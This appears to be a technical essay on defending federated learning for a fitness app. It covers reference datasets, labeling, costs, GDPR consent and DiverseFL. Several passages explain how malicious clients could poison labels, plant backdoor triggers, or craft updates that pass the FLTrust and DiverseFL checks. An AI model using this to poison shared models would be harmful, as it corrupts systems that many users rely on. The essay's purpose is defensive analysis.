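| Volunteers | Medium, because they usually follow prompts | Uneven without review | Unpredictable | Little pay, but publicity and review | High, because anybody can answer |
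| Opt-in users | High | High if labels arise from normal use | Fast for a large app | Low per example | Medium, because malicious clients can opt in |
| Employees | Medium, because they use the product but are unusual users | High with instructions | Fast | Working time | Low, apart from insiders |
| Paid annotators | Low, because they stage or only label examples | High with repeated labels | Fast | Highest per example, but predictable | Medium, because some cheat for the fee |

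For the fitness app, opt-in users seem to be the best main source of data. A small group of employees or paid participants, recorded under supervision, could provide a check on that data.

### Who can supply the label

Many federated systems get labels from normal use. According to *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (2019), which describes Google's production system, applications typically infer labels from clicks or typed words. For next-word prediction, the label is the word the user types next, so no annotator has to read the text, though the contributor still has to reveal it to the server.

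Labels from real use can be better than perfect labels on artificial examples. Google's *Predicting Text Selections with Federated Learning* (2021) describes a model that predicts which stretch of text a user wants to select. Google first took names and other entities that websites had marked up, inserted them into random text, and trained the model on the result. The labels were reliable, but the entities were more neatly formatted than what people type on phones, and the surrounding text was unrealistic. Google replaced this data with users' real interactions, which stayed on their devices.

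Photographs usually have to be labeled by a person, who has to see them to do it. McMahan and Ramage give learning dog breeds from carefully labeled examples as a problem that federated learning can't solve, presumably because a phone has no record of the breeds in its owner's dog pictures. If a company finds a way to get labels on clients' phones, it can often use the same method for the sample. For example, contributors could label their own photographs, and reviewers would see only the pictures that contributors had approved.

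Motion data is different because an annotator can't reliably recognize an activity from sensor readings. Even the trained classifier that Anguita's group tested mistook 57 of 491 sitting examples for standing. The label has to come from the contributor or from a video, which reveals much more about the person than the sensor data does. The company could limit this intrusion by asking only a random fifth of contributors for video. That would let it estimate the error rate, but most of the wrong labels would stay in the sample.

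### How much repeated labeling helps

If annotators are right 90% of the time, 300 examples with one label each will contain about 30 errors. The company can reduce this number by asking three annotators about each example and taking the majority answer. If they make mistakes independently and the question has two possible answers, the chance that the majority is wrong is

$$3\times0.1^2\times0.9+0.1^3=0.028$$

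That leaves about 8 wrong labels out of 300.

| Procedure | Labels needed for 300 examples | Wrong labels on average |
|---|---|---|
| One annotator | 300 | 30 |
| Two annotators, with a third if they disagree | 654 | 8.4 |
| Majority of three | 900 | 8.4 |
| Majority of five | 1,500 | 2.6 |

Common Voice asks for a third vote only when the first two disagree. This gives the same answer as always asking three people, because a third vote can't change the result once two agree. At 90% accuracy, two annotators disagree 18% of the time, so the rule needs an average of 2.18 labels per example instead of three.

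With four activities to choose from, people who make mistakes may choose different wrong answers. If each wrong answer is equally likely, a majority vote among three people gives about 3 wrong labels out of 300 and leaves 5 or 6 examples with no majority, which the company can discard.

Majority voting helps less when annotators all mislabel some of the same examples. Suppose every annotator gets the same 5% of examples wrong and makes enough independent mistakes on the rest to reach an overall error rate of 10%. A majority of three would then leave about 17 wrong labels instead of 8. A blurred video of somebody leaning on a stool might mislead every annotator, and discarding it is better than asking more people to label it.

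A simplified model shows how wrong labels affect the reference. Suppose there are only two activities, all recordings of an activity look alike, and the model gives the right activity a probability $p$. Under the usual loss for classifiers, an example with a correct label pulls the model toward the right answer with strength $1-p$, and one with a wrong label pulls it away with strength $p$. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels is wrong, the net pull is

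$$(1-\varepsilon)(1-p)-\varepsilon p=1-p-\varepsilon$$

With 10% wrong labels, the reference update shrinks to zero when the model reaches 90% confidence and reverses direction beyond that. Reducing the errors to 2.8% raises the limit to about 97%. Real recordings vary in difficulty, and a model is usually least certain about the hard ones, so correct labels on those should keep the reference useful for longer. This calculation still explains why a few wrong labels can do little harm early in training and a lot near the end, when correctly labeled examples change the model very little.

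Reviewing every example is much easier for a small sample than for a large collection. A company with 800 short recordings could check them all in a few days. In the Pashto collection, volunteers had reviewed only 61% of the 107,781 clips by September 2025, and had rejected about 8% of those. Rahman and ur Rehman attribute the backlog to recordings arriving faster than volunteers could check them. *Bengali Common Voice Speech Dataset for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2022) reports that only 14% of the dataset's 399 hours had been validated by at least one user.

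### What a complete sample costs

Cao and colleagues say that collecting and labeling about 100 examples is "often affordable" but give no price. The following estimate is for 200 contributors who each record four activities once. The company recruits 220 people to allow for rejected recordings. All the rates are illustrative assumptions, not published prices.

| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
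| Payments to contributors | 220 people, 20 minutes each at $15 an hour | $1,100 |
| Recruitment fee | 30% of payments | $330 |
| Review | 880 recordings, 2.18 one-minute checks each at $20 an hour | $640 |
| Recording and approval screens in the app | 160 hours at $100 | $16,000 |
| Consent form and legal advice | 40 hours at $300 | $12,000 |
| Storage system with access limits and deletion | 80 hours at $100 | $8,000 |
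| **Total** | | **$38,070** |

The first three items grow with the sample and make up only about 5% of the total. Halving the number of contributors would save roughly $1,000, and doubling everybody's pay would add about $2,000. The other costs would be nearly the same for 20 contributors as for 2,000. The company's spending on data storage goes toward protecting the sensor data and being able to delete it, since the data takes up almost no disk space. At 50 readings per second from six channels, 800 recordings of 15 seconds fill about 14 megabytes.

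Once the company has paid the fixed costs, saving money is a weak reason to limit the number of contributors. Privacy is a stronger reason, because each additional person gives up some of it. Cost would matter more for labeling photographs or medical scans, because an hour of a specialist's time costs far more than an hour of watching people climb stairs.

### Attackers among the contributors

FLTrust limits the influence of every client, but no comparable limit applies to the contributors, whose examples determine the reference. If 5% of clients are malicious and the company enrolls 200 at random, about 10 contributors will be attackers. The chance of enrolling no attackers is less than one in 25,000.

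This calculation assumes that attackers accept the invitation no more often than honest users. Suppose instead that every attacker accepts but only 1% of honest users do. If the company invites 20,000 random users and 5% of them are attackers, 1,000 attackers and 190 honest users accept, so attackers make up 84% of the volunteers. Even if only 0.1% of users were attackers, they would make up about 9% of the volunteers. A low acceptance rate among honest users is therefore a security problem. If better pay and an easier procedure raised it from 1% to 20%, the attackers' share in the first case would fall from 84% to 21%.

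An open call is riskier than recruiting by invitation because attackers can sign themselves up. If 200 honest users volunteer, an attacker who registers 200 fake accounts can take half the places.

Published measurements of how a contaminated sample affects scoring are hard to find. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that FLTrust may not withstand a poisoned root dataset, which they say could result if examples are collected from the internet or an insider poisons them. They don't test this, and the bias experiments don't measure it either, since those root datasets had the wrong mix of classes but correct labels.

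In the two-activity model, ten attackers among 200 contributors could stop the reference from improving the model beyond 95% confidence. In the four-activity sample, each attacker would need to mislabel only the stair recording as "sitting" and could label the other three correctly. Only 10 of the 800 recordings would be wrong, but they would be 5% of the stair recordings. Beyond 95% confidence, the part of the reference that concerns stairs would favor clients who flipped the same label.

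A backdoor may be even harder to notice. In the earlier two-parameter example, the clean reference was (1, 0), and a malicious client that sent (0.6, 0.8) got a trust score of 0.6. Suppose the ten attackers add the trigger vibration to their recordings, and these recordings change the second parameter as much as everyone else's change the first. The reference becomes about (0.71, 0.71). The malicious client now scores 0.99, while an honest client that sends (1, 0) scores only 0.71. Ten recordings could have that much effect when the model is nearly trained, because it has little left to learn from the clean recordings but has not yet learned the trigger.

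Limiting how many recordings each person can contribute greatly reduces the harm attackers can do. Without a limit, each of the ten attackers could upload 50 mislabeled stair recordings, and the sample would have 500 wrong examples of stairs instead of 10, alongside 190 correct ones. A limit per account doesn't work if one person can open 50 accounts, so the company also needs to check that different accounts belong to different people.

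The company could require an account that is at least a year old, proof that the recording came from a genuine phone, or a bank account in the contributor's name for payment. These checks make fake contributors harder to create, but they can't detect a real person who lies or a real phone that an attacker controls. Requiring identity documents would mean collecting more personal data and would probably discourage the people who worry most about privacy.

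Manual review can catch a stair recording labeled "sitting" if the reviewer has a video of it. If reviewers found 90% of such recordings, the ten wrong examples would fall to about one. They would be much less likely to find a backdoor, because the video can show a normal climb while the attacker adds a short vibration to the sensor data. A program could flag recordings whose labels disagree with the current model's predictions. That would catch many wrong labels, but it would also flag recordings from wheelchair users, so a person should examine each flagged recording before rejecting it.

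Cao and colleagues suggest, as future work, giving more influence to the more trustworthy parts of a root dataset. The fitness company could record 20 people under supervision and compute a separate reference from their data. If this reference differed greatly from the open sample's, the company would examine the open sample before using it. The supervised group could not replace the open sample, because 20 people would include too few unusual users.

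The server could also compute a gradient for each contributor and combine these with a trimmed mean instead of a plain average. This would limit the influence of a few attackers, and an honest majority is easier to ensure among 200 checked contributors than among a million phones. But, as when it is applied to clients, the trimmed mean would tend to discard contributors whose data is rare, and the company may have recruited them for that reason.

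### Replacing old recordings

A sample also becomes less representative of current users as it ages. People buy phones with different sensors, move them from trouser pockets to winter coats, and start riding electric scooters. The problem is clearest for keyboards. *Federated Learning Of Out-Of-Vocabulary Words* (2019) describes learning the words that users frequently type as an important part of developing a keyboard. A word that came into use after the company collected its sample is in effect a class missing from that sample.

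The company could replace the 17 oldest contributors every month. No recording would then be much more than a year old, and the average age would be about six months. At the assumed rates, this would cost less than $200 a month. Replacement would also eventually remove an attacker's recordings and reduce the bias from reusing the same examples.

Finding new people may be harder than paying them. After the jump in 2024, recruitment to the Pashto collection slowed to 28 new speakers in one quarter and 20 in the next. The fitness company would need about 50 new people per quarter who fit the right quotas. If it replaced a departing wheelchair user with whoever volunteered next, the sample would gradually lose the groups the company had worked to include.

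To see whether replacement is fast enough, the company can adapt its split-half check by putting the older contributors in one half and the newer ones in the other. If these halves agree much less than random halves do, either users' behavior has changed or the newcomers' data is wrong. The comparison doesn't show which, so somebody has to look at the new recordings before the company discards the old ones.

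Asking existing contributors to record again would be cheaper than recruiting new ones and would keep the rare groups in the sample. The new recordings would capture new phones and changes of season, but they would miss people who started using the app after the company chose its contributors. Combining the two approaches seems sensible, with contributors who are hard to replace recording again and new people replacing the rest.

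## What consent and data-protection law require

Once a contributor approves an upload, the fitness company holds her personal data and needs a legal ground for keeping it. This is true even if the company files the recording under a number instead of her name, because it can still link the number to her account. If the app has users in the EU, the main law is the *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR.

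### What makes consent valid

Article 4(11) of the GDPR defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" indication of a person's wishes. The person must give it through a statement or a clear action, so a pre-ticked box doesn't count. Under Article 7, the company must be able to prove that each contributor consented and make withdrawing consent as easy as giving it.

Consent is free only if a user can refuse without being penalized. The company can't lock the app's stair counter until she contributes recordings, because the counter works without them. It can probably pay contributors. European regulators don't rule out incentives, but they expect the company to show that people could still refuse. The $5 assumed earlier for 20 minutes' work is unlikely to pressure anyone, but demanding it back from someone who withdraws the next day would penalize her for withdrawing.

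A user's consent to federated training doesn't cover handing over raw recordings, because consent extends only to the purpose and kind of processing that the company described. If the company told a user that her recordings would stay on her phone, and now wants to store them on a server and show a video of her to two reviewers, it has to ask again on a separate screen. Refusing must not change her federated training settings.

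The screen could read:

> We would like to keep four recordings of your movements on our server for up to 12 months. We will use them to check whether updates from other phones are safe to add to our activity model. Two reviewers will watch your video to confirm the label, and then we will delete the video. You can withdraw at any time under Settings, and we will delete your recordings. Models we have already trained may still reflect how we used them. The app works the same whether or not you take part.

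Article 13 requires further details, which can go on a linked page. They include the company's name and contact details, the legal basis, anyone else who receives the data, any transfer outside the EU, and the right to complain to a regulator. The company should save the version of the notice that each contributor saw, because a record that she tapped "agree" doesn't by itself show what she agreed to.

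### Disability data and access to the phone

Article 9 prohibits the use of certain sensitive data, including health data, unless one of a short list of exceptions applies. For the fitness company, the realistic exception is explicit consent. This requires more than a general "I agree", so the contributor should confirm a statement that names the sensitive data, such as "I agree that the company may store the fact that I use a wheelchair together with my recordings."

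Ordinary recordings of walking may fall outside Article 9, but a wheelchair user's recordings probably don't, because the EU's Court of Justice reads the sensitive categories broadly enough to include data that reveal sensitive information indirectly. Filling the group quotas also creates health data before any recording starts. If the company asks 5,000 users about disabilities to find 20 wheelchair users, it needs explicit consent for the question itself, and it should promptly delete the answers of everyone it doesn't recruit.

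A separate law, the ePrivacy Directive, requires a company to get consent before reading information stored on a user's device, whether or not the information is personal (Article 5(3)). The main exception is for access strictly necessary to provide a service the user has requested. European regulators interpret "information stored" to include sensor readings and results that an app computes on the phone and sends back. On that reading, federated updates may need consent too, even though the raw recordings never leave the phone. For the sample, a company can obtain both kinds of consent on one screen if it explains both the upload and the later use.

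### Employees, children and bystanders

Employees are convenient contributors, but their consent may not be freely given. Someone whose manager asks for recordings may worry that refusing will hurt her next review, even if the consent form says it won't. European regulators therefore consider consent unsuitable for most data processing at work, except when refusing has no adverse consequences. Their example is a film crew in an office, where employees who don't want to be filmed get equivalent desks elsewhere during filming.

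The fitness company could meet that standard if someone outside the employee's chain of command collected the recordings and no manager could see who took part. Even then, it should avoid asking employees about disabilities. Employees also depend on their right of access to find out what data an employer holds about them. According to a European Trade Union Institute study described in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, pending EU reforms would give employers more grounds to refuse such requests.

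When an online service relies on a child's own consent, Article 8 of the GDPR sets the minimum age at 16 and lets member states lower it to 13. Below that age, a parent must agree, and the company must make reasonable efforts to check that they have. Leaving out everyone under 18 would be simpler, but the reference would contain no children's movements. If many children use the app, the company could invite parents and children to supervised sessions instead.

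A contributor can consent only for herself, but the friend who films her climb may also record a neighbor on the stairs who hasn't consented. This is easy to avoid for motion data, because the app can record video without sound, ask for an empty staircase and blur any other faces before the upload.

Getting consent is much harder for a keyboard. Suppose a contributor to a next-word sample types "Anna's biopsy was positive." The sentence is health data about Anna, and the contributor can't give explicit consent on her behalf. Excluding messages that Anna sent doesn't help, because the contributor wrote this one. Cutting text into short phrases and removing names, as Google did with its Gboard snippets, reduces the problem, but "biopsy was positive" could still identify Anna to someone who knows the contributor. The safest sample would contain only text that people write specifically for it,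 but that text is less realistic.

### Legitimate interests and contract

Consent is one of six legal bases in Article 6 of the GDPR. The two main alternatives are legitimate interests, which doesn't require asking the user first, and contract.

| Basis | What the company must show | How a contributor gets out | Suitability for the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | A free, informed and specific choice | Withdraws at any time | Best for volunteers and opt-in users |
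| Legitimate interests | A real interest, no less intrusive way to serve it, and no overriding rights | Objects, after which the company must stop unless it has compelling grounds | Weak for raw recordings |
| Contract | The recording is indispensable to what the person signed up for | Ends the contract | Possible for paid participants |

If the legitimate-interests basis allowed the company to take recordings from 200 randomly chosen users without asking, the sample would no longer depend on who volunteers. This would be a large technical advantage, because in the earlier calculation 200 volunteers could be worth as little as 8 random users.

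The legal case for this is weak. According to European Law Blog's *A Tempting Shortcut*, a company must satisfy all three parts of the test in the table, and processing is necessary only if no suitable alternative interferes less with people's rights. Preventing poisoning is a real interest, but asking for volunteers is a less intrusive way to serve it. To argue that volunteers are too unrepresentative, the company would need measurements that prove it. It would also have to explain why users who had read that their recordings stay on their phones should have expected otherwise. Even if it won these arguments, the ePrivacy rule would require consent before the company read the recordings from the phones.

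The app's terms of service can't provide the contract basis for uploading a user's recordings, because the app can count her steps without uploading them. An agreement with a paid participant can provide that basis, since making recordings is what she agreed to do. But neither contract nor legitimate interests is among the exceptions in Article 9, so using a paid participant's disability data still requires explicit consent.

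The company should choose its lawful basis before it collects any data. If it tells contributors that it relies on consent and then switches to legitimate interests when someone withdraws, the choice it offered was misleading from the start.

### Proposed changes to the GDPR

These rules may change. On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending several digital laws together, including the GDPR, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. One new article would state that companies may develop and operate AI under legitimate interests.

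In the Council of the EU, the member states moved this clause into a non-binding recital in May 2026 and restored it as Article 88 bis in September. They agreed their position on 21 October, as the Council's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, and the European Parliament is expected to settle its own position in February 2027, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, a report on the German news site netzpolitik.org. Negotiations can begin only once Parliament has settled its position, so the present rules still apply.

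Critics disagree about how much Article 88 bis would change. The privacy group noyb, quoted in Cybernews' *EU AI data plan could open Europeans' data to Big Tech*, calls it a blank check for AI companies. The European Law Blog article makes the more precise criticism that settling the first part of the three-part test in advance could influence the other two, even though the test would formally remain. The first part was never the difficulty for the fitness company, which would still have to show that it couldn't use volunteers instead.

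The Council's text also makes an exception for sensitive data left over in AI datasets. It might cover a stray medical detail in a keyboard sample, but is unlikely to cover a company that deliberately recruits wheelchair users. Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* lists new cases in which reading data from a phone would not require consent, such as measuring audiences or keeping the device secure. Uploading raw recordings to protect a shared model does not clearly fit either of these.

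The Commission also wanted to narrow the definition of personal data, so that information would not be personal for an organization that can't identify the person behind it. The EU's data-protection authorities objected in February 2026 (National Law Review, *Towards a Contextual Concept of Personal Data Under the GDPR*, 2026), and the Council kept the current definition. Either definition would cover the fitness company's recordings, because the company needs to know whose they are in order to delete them.

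The most practical change may concern data breaches. If someone stole the sample today, the company would normally have 72 hours to notify the regulator, unless the theft was unlikely to put anyone at risk. According to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), the Council would require a report only when the risk is likely to be high, and would allow 96 hours.

Under the California Consumer Privacy Act, a covered company can generally collect an adult's data without asking permission if it explains what it collects and why, and keeps its use proportionate to that purpose. People can ask the company to delete their data, subject to more exceptions than in the EU, and employees have the same rights as customers. The company could therefore build its sample in California without the GDPR's form of consent, as long as it doesn't tell users that their recordings never leave their phones. California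 is stricter on one point, because recording a confidential conversation requires the consent of everyone in it. This is another reason to leave the sound out of the videos.

### When a contributor withdraws

Suppose the woman who recorded her stair climb taps "withdraw" after four months, in the same settings menu where she agreed. The server looks up her contributor number and marks her four recordings as unusable, so the next reference update leaves them out.

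Under FLTrust, this takes full effect in the next round, because the server computes a new reference each time. BANT takes longer because it blends each round's weights with earlier ones. If the old weights counted for half the blend, the direct effect of her recordings on the weights would halve each round and fall below 0.1% of its original size after ten rounds.

The company must then erase the recordings under Article 17, unless it has another legal ground for keeping them. It must also delete any copies that reviewers or contractors hold and anything it computed from her recordings alone, such as a stored gradient. Backups may take longer to clear. If the company keeps a list of deleted contributor numbers, it can remove her data again whenever it restores a backup. It may keep a minimal record of her consent to prove that the earlier use was lawful. The company then needs to find a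 replacement contributor from the same group.

The law is less clear about what should happen to the trained model. Under Article 7(3), withdrawal doesn't make earlier processing unlawful, so the company did nothing wrong by scoring updates with her recordings for four months. But if the model contains her personal data, continuing to use the model is new processing. The EDPB (2024), the board of European data-protection authorities, declined in Opinion 28/2024 to treat every model trained on personal data as anonymous and said each should be assessed case by case. According to Global Relay's *EDPB opinion on AI models and use of personal data*, a model counts as anonymous if it is very unlikely that anyone could identify the people whose data was used or extract that data through queries.

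Removing her influence exactly would mean repeating every round in which the server used her recordings. With 500 rounds of 1,000 phones each, that would take 500,000 training sessions, and the phones no longer hold the same data. Her influence is also small. In the earlier noise model, removing one of 200 contributors turns the reference by about 2 degrees. If the model has 3,400 parameters, as in Cao's phone-activity test, an honest client's trust score typically changes by about 0.0005 from a normal value of 0.44. These differences can build up over many rounds, but they are very unlikely to add up to a copy of her stair climb. Deleting the recordings and keeping the model therefore seems defensible, provided the company has tested what the model reveals.

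Consent that was never valid is more serious. If the company pressured employees into contributing, its use of their recordings was unlawful from the first round. A badly worded consent screen could also make consent invalid. Under the EDPB's opinion, regulators can then order the company to delete the 14 megabytes of recordings or even the whole model.

### What the trained model reveals about the sample

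FLTrust limits leakage because the server never adds the reference update to the model. The server combines only client updates, and the sample affects only their relative weights and the common length to which the server scales them. With 1,000 clients, the sample therefore influences the model through at most 1,000 independent numbers per round. Methods that mix the reference into the model, such as BR-DRAG, expose the sample more directly.

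A malicious client can still learn something from these numbers. Suppose an attacker has a copy of a person's four recordings and wants to know whether she contributed them to the sample. He computes the update they would produce and has his client send it. If the recordings are in the sample, they are also part of the reference, so the update agrees with the reference slightly better than it otherwise would.

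Under the noise model, with 200 contributors and the same assumptions as before, the attacker's update would get a trust score of about 0.16 if the person had contributed and 0.13 if she hadn't. Late in training, when a single example's noise-to-signal ratio has risen from 100 to 400, the scores would be 0.10 and 0.05.

The attacker sees only how the model changes, not the scores. Other clients' updates would hide the effect of one phone, but an attacker with 100 of the 1,000 phones could still compare two updates. Half of the attacker's phones would send the update from her recordings, and the other half would send one from recordings known not to be in the sample. The attacker could then estimate which update received more weight by comparing how far the model moved in each direction.

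This is a calculation rather than a demonstrated attack. None of the FLTrust tests described earlier measured what the final model reveals about the root dataset. The nearest result is from Perifanis and Pavlidis, who recovered labels from a client's update, a different kind of leak. The attacker would also need to have a person's recordings already, and would learn only that she contributed. That matters little for a fitness app but could matter a lot if every contributor were a patient at a Parkinson's disease clinic.

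Reconstructing unknown recordings would be much harder. The attacker would need about 3,400 independent measurements, one for each model parameter, to recover the reference, which changes every round. He would then have to separate the 800 recordings the server averaged.

The company could add random noise to the reference, since scoring still works with a noisy one. Noise of the same magnitude as the true gradient would lower the reference's cosine with that gradient from 0.90 to 0.67. Over hundreds of rounds, however, that much noise would be far too little to guarantee strong differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much anyone can learn about one person from the results. As an easier precaution, the company could run the attack above on its own model, using some recordings from the sample and some from people who never contributed.

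### Two hundred contributors and a million clients

The stored recordings are a greater risk than the model. A thief who copied the server's files would get all 800 recordings, and the way a person walks can help identify them. The harm from stolen motion data would probably be modest if the company had already deleted the videos. If the company made a keyboard or a photo app instead, the same theft would expose what 200 people had written or their pictures.

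The contributors chose to accept some exposure, and in return all million users get a model that is harder to poison. The exposure is certain, but the benefit is uncertain because none of the poisoning cases NIST documents involves a federated phone model.

Users outside the consented sample also lose some privacy, because the server has to see each user's update to score it, and ordinary secure aggregation would prevent that. An update can reveal which activities a phone has recently recorded. A small loss of privacy for a million people may outweigh a larger loss for 200. The company could avoid part of this loss by scoring updates inside an enclave, a protected area of the processor that its own staff can't read.

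Some users will object that any central collection breaks the promise that made them trust the app. The objection is reasonable, and a consent form doesn't resolve it. Once the app can upload raw recordings, nothing technical stops the company from asking for 20,000 contributors next year or using the recordings to train another product. Users can't easily check what the company does, and the new upload code gives attackers another target.

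The strength of this objection depends on what the company promised. If it told users that recordings never leave the phone, it must correct that statement before it invites anyone, even if only 200 people accept. If it promised that recordings stay on the phone unless the owner chooses to send them, collecting a voluntary sample is consistent with that promise.

The company could meet much of the objection by collecting the sample through a separate app. The main app would then contain no code for uploading raw recordings, which outside researchers could check by inspecting the app. But contributors would have to install a second app, so fewer would take part, and those who did would probably be even less typical of the main app's users.

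## Taking a small sample from every client

With a single consented sample, the server judges every client against the same reference, so an honest user who moves differently from the contributors gets a low score. *Mitigating Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (Prakash and Avestimehr, 2020) proposed DiverseFL, which avoids this by having every client share a small sample of its own data. The server then compares each client's updates with that client's sample.

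### How DiverseFL works

1. Before training, each client selects 1% to 3% of its examples, with the classes in the same proportions as in its full dataset. It encrypts them and uploads them once to an enclave on the server.
2. In each round, the server sends out the current model, and the clients train it and return their updates as usual.
3. The enclave trains the same model on each client's sample separately, which gives one reference update per client.
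4. The enclave compares each client's update with that client's reference.
5. The server averages the updates that pass, giving them equal weight, and ignores the others for that round.

If $g_i$ is the update from client $i$ and $\tilde g_i$ is its reference, the update passes when

$$\langle \tilde g_i, g_i\rangle>0\qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.5<\frac{\lVert g_i\rVert}{\lVert\tilde g_i\rVert}<2$$

The first condition accepts any update whose direction is within 90 degrees of the reference. The second rejects updates that are less than half or more than twice the length of the reference. An update counts either fully or not at all, whereas FLTrust gives each client a graded weight. A client that fails in one round can pass in the next, which suits clients with temporary faults.

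The enclave is meant to keep the samples private from the company. Before it uploads anything, a phone can use remote attestation to check which program the enclave is running. *Private Computation Space* (2026), which describes a federated system for agriculture, explains that the hardware measures the software it has loaded and signs the result. The client's side then compares the result with a fingerprint of the published program. The first version of DiverseFL had no enclave, and clients sent their samples directly to the server.

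### Tests with 23 clients

Prakash's group tested DiverseFL on handwritten digits (MNIST) and on small photographs in 10 classes (CIFAR-10) and 100 classes (CIFAR-100). They divided each dataset among 23 clients so that each client's examples came mostly from one or a few classes. Krum and the median do badly on data divided this way.

With five faulty clients, DiverseFL reached 80.8% accuracy in one test. An idealized "oracle" server, one that is told which clients are faulty and excludes them, reached 81.0%. With 17 faulty clients, both scored 28.5%. The six healthy clients held only about a quarter of the data and probably few of the classes, so even perfect filtering could not produce a good model.

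In an earlier experiment on handwritten digits with 20 clients, the direction test clearly separated faulty updates from healthy ones. In each of the 1,000 rounds, five clients chosen at random either flipped their labels or reversed their updates. One client was faulty in 254 rounds, and its update passed the direction test in only one of them. Healthy updates always passed, and their lengths stayed close to those of their references.

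These faults are easy to detect when the server has a clean sample from the same client. If a client holds only threes and labels them all as another digit, its update opposes a reference update computed from correctly labeled threes. The DiverseFL experiments also included a backdoor in which faulty clients labeled fours as nines and multiplied their updates by four. DiverseFL kept the backdoor's success rate low, but the clean samples included correctly labeled fours. A hidden trigger that appears in no sample would be harder to catch.

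The amount of data per client is small in these experiments, but the total grows with the number of clients. In the table, each phone in the fitness app is assumed to hold 300 recordings.

| Setting | Clients | Examples per client | 1% from each client | Total uploaded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 23 | 2,609 | 26 | 600 |
| CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 | 23 | 2,174 | 22 | 500 |
| Fitness app | 1,000,000 | 300 | 3 | 3,000,000 |

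The 600 digits are similar in size to the root datasets that other methods use. For the fitness app, however, taking 1% from every client would produce three million recordings, compared with 800 in the consented sample. Even if the company asked for a sample only when it first selected a phone for training, it would have data from about 394,000 people after 500 rounds of 1,000 randomly chosen phones.

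The enclave must also compute a separate reference for every client in a round. According to Prakash and Avestimehr, one enclave can serve up to 316 clients with 1% samples, but only 150 on CIFAR-10 and 119 on CIFAR-100. With 3% samples, it can serve 38 to 105. At those rates, a round of 1,000 phones would need 4 to 27 enclaves. The fitness model is much smaller than an image network, so computing power would probably be less of an obstacle than collecting the data.

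### Why unusual clients keep their influence

In the earlier example, wheelchair users made up 1% of the clients but got only about 0.01% of the weight, even when the shared sample included them in proportion. Under DiverseFL, a wheelchair user's own recordings produce a reference close to her update, so the update passes and gets the same weight as anyone else's, which gives wheelchair users 1% of the total.

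The method also works when users honestly disagree about labels. A wheelchair user who labels wheeling along a street as "walking" does so in both her sample and her training data, so her update agrees with her reference, whatever labels other people use.

A sample of three recordings may still be too small for an honest phone to pass the length test. In the earlier noise model, noise makes a gradient longer, and averaging more examples reduces the effect. The expected ratio of the update's length to the reference's length is about

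$$\sqrt{\frac{1+r/m}{1+r/n}}$$

where $m$ is the number of examples in the client's training batch, $n$ is the number in its sample, and $r$ is the noise-to-signal ratio of one example. With $r=100$, a batch of 32 and a sample of three, the ratio is 0.35, and the server rejects the update. The phone would have to share seven recordings to pass on average. One person's recordings resemble one another, so $r$ may be much lower than 100. At $r=10$, three recordings would be enough.

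This effect may help explain why sample size mattered more in some of the image experiments. In the first version of the paper, increasing the samples from 1% to 3% made no significant difference on digits, helped slightly on CIFAR-10 and helped noticeably on CIFAR-100. Prakash and Avestimehr attribute the CIFAR-100 result mainly to the number of classes. But each client trained on batches of 10% of its data, so when noise dominates, the formula gives a ratio of about 0.32 with a 1% sample and 0.55 with a 3% sample. The smaller sample could have caused the server to reject honest updates late in training.

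People's habits also change after a one-time upload. A user who broke her leg and began using a wheelchair would still have a reference based on walking, and her honest updates might fail the server's check until she uploaded new recordings.

### Why attackers can pass

DiverseFL assumes that clients are honest but may malfunction, and that their samples are clean. It could catch a phone whose motion sensor changed units after a software update, because the phone would have uploaded its sample before the fault appeared. An attacker could escape detection by preparing the sample and the updates to match.

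A malicious client could relabel all its stair recordings as "sitting" and then select its sample from the relabeled data. The enclave would train on the same false labels, so the reference would point toward the attacker's goal and the poisoned update would pass with full weight. The attacker could also plant a backdoor by including recordings that contain the trigger in the sample. If 20% of the clients did this, they would have about 20% of the weight, much as under plain averaging.

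The server cannot distinguish this client from the wheelchair user who labels wheeling as "walking". Each client's sample matches its updates but conflicts with other people's labels. With a shared sample, the server may wrongly reject the honest user's updates, while with individual samples it accepts the attacker's. Choosing between shared and individual samples requires outside information about which labels are right.

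A malicious client can also do harm after giving the server a clean sample. It knows its own data and the current model, so it can compute its reference almost exactly. If the reference is (1, 0), the client can send (0.02, 1.99), which barely passes both of DiverseFL's tests and pushes almost entirely sideways. Under FLTrust, after weighting by the trust score, a client can push sideways by at most half the reference's length. DiverseFL allows nearly twice the reference's length, about four times as much.

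The length test has a further weakness if the attacker controls the sample. In a logistic regression such as the one Cao's group used for phone activity, an example's gradient grows with the size of its inputs. Mislabeled recordings with extremely large sensor values would produce a very long reference and allow a very long update. The enclave could prevent this by rejecting sensor values outside a normal range, but that wouldn't stop false labels on recordings with normal values.

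The first version of the paper suggests that people could review the samples before training and remove clients with corrupted data, such as cat pictures labeled as dogs. At the review rates assumed earlier, checking three recordings from each of a million phones would cost about $2.2 million, and reviewers would need a video to go with each recording. The enclave is also meant to prevent anybody from looking at the samples. Automatically checking the labels inside the enclave would again flag people with unusual data.

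The later version of the paper includes a convergence theorem that allows any number of malicious clients, which may seem to contradict all this. The theorem assumes that every client's sample comes from its true data distribution, so it excludes poisoned samples. It also fails to guarantee convergence when the samples are clean. In each round, the theorem multiplies the bound on the model's initial error by a factor $q$, where

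$$q\ge\sqrt{1-a^2}+a,\qquad a=\frac{\mu}{2L}$$

Here $\mu$ is the smallest curvature of the loss and $L$ is the largest. Since $\mu$ can't exceed $L$, $a$ is above 0 and at most 0.5, and $q$ is always greater than 1. If $a$ is 0.1, the bound grows by at least 9% per round instead of shrinking. The case for DiverseFL therefore depends on its experiments, which used clean samples.

### Consent as a condition of taking part

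DiverseFL can't evaluate a client that uploads no sample, so a user who refuses to share recordings can't take part in training. If the server instead uses samples only from users who consent, those who refuse can still help train the model.

If the company withheld the stair counter from people who refused, the consent of those who agreed would probably be invalid, for the reasons given in the previous section. Consent would be more likely to be valid if the app worked the same way for everyone and only the phones of people who agreed took part in training. If a user later withdrew, the enclave would have to delete her sample, so her phone would also leave the training.

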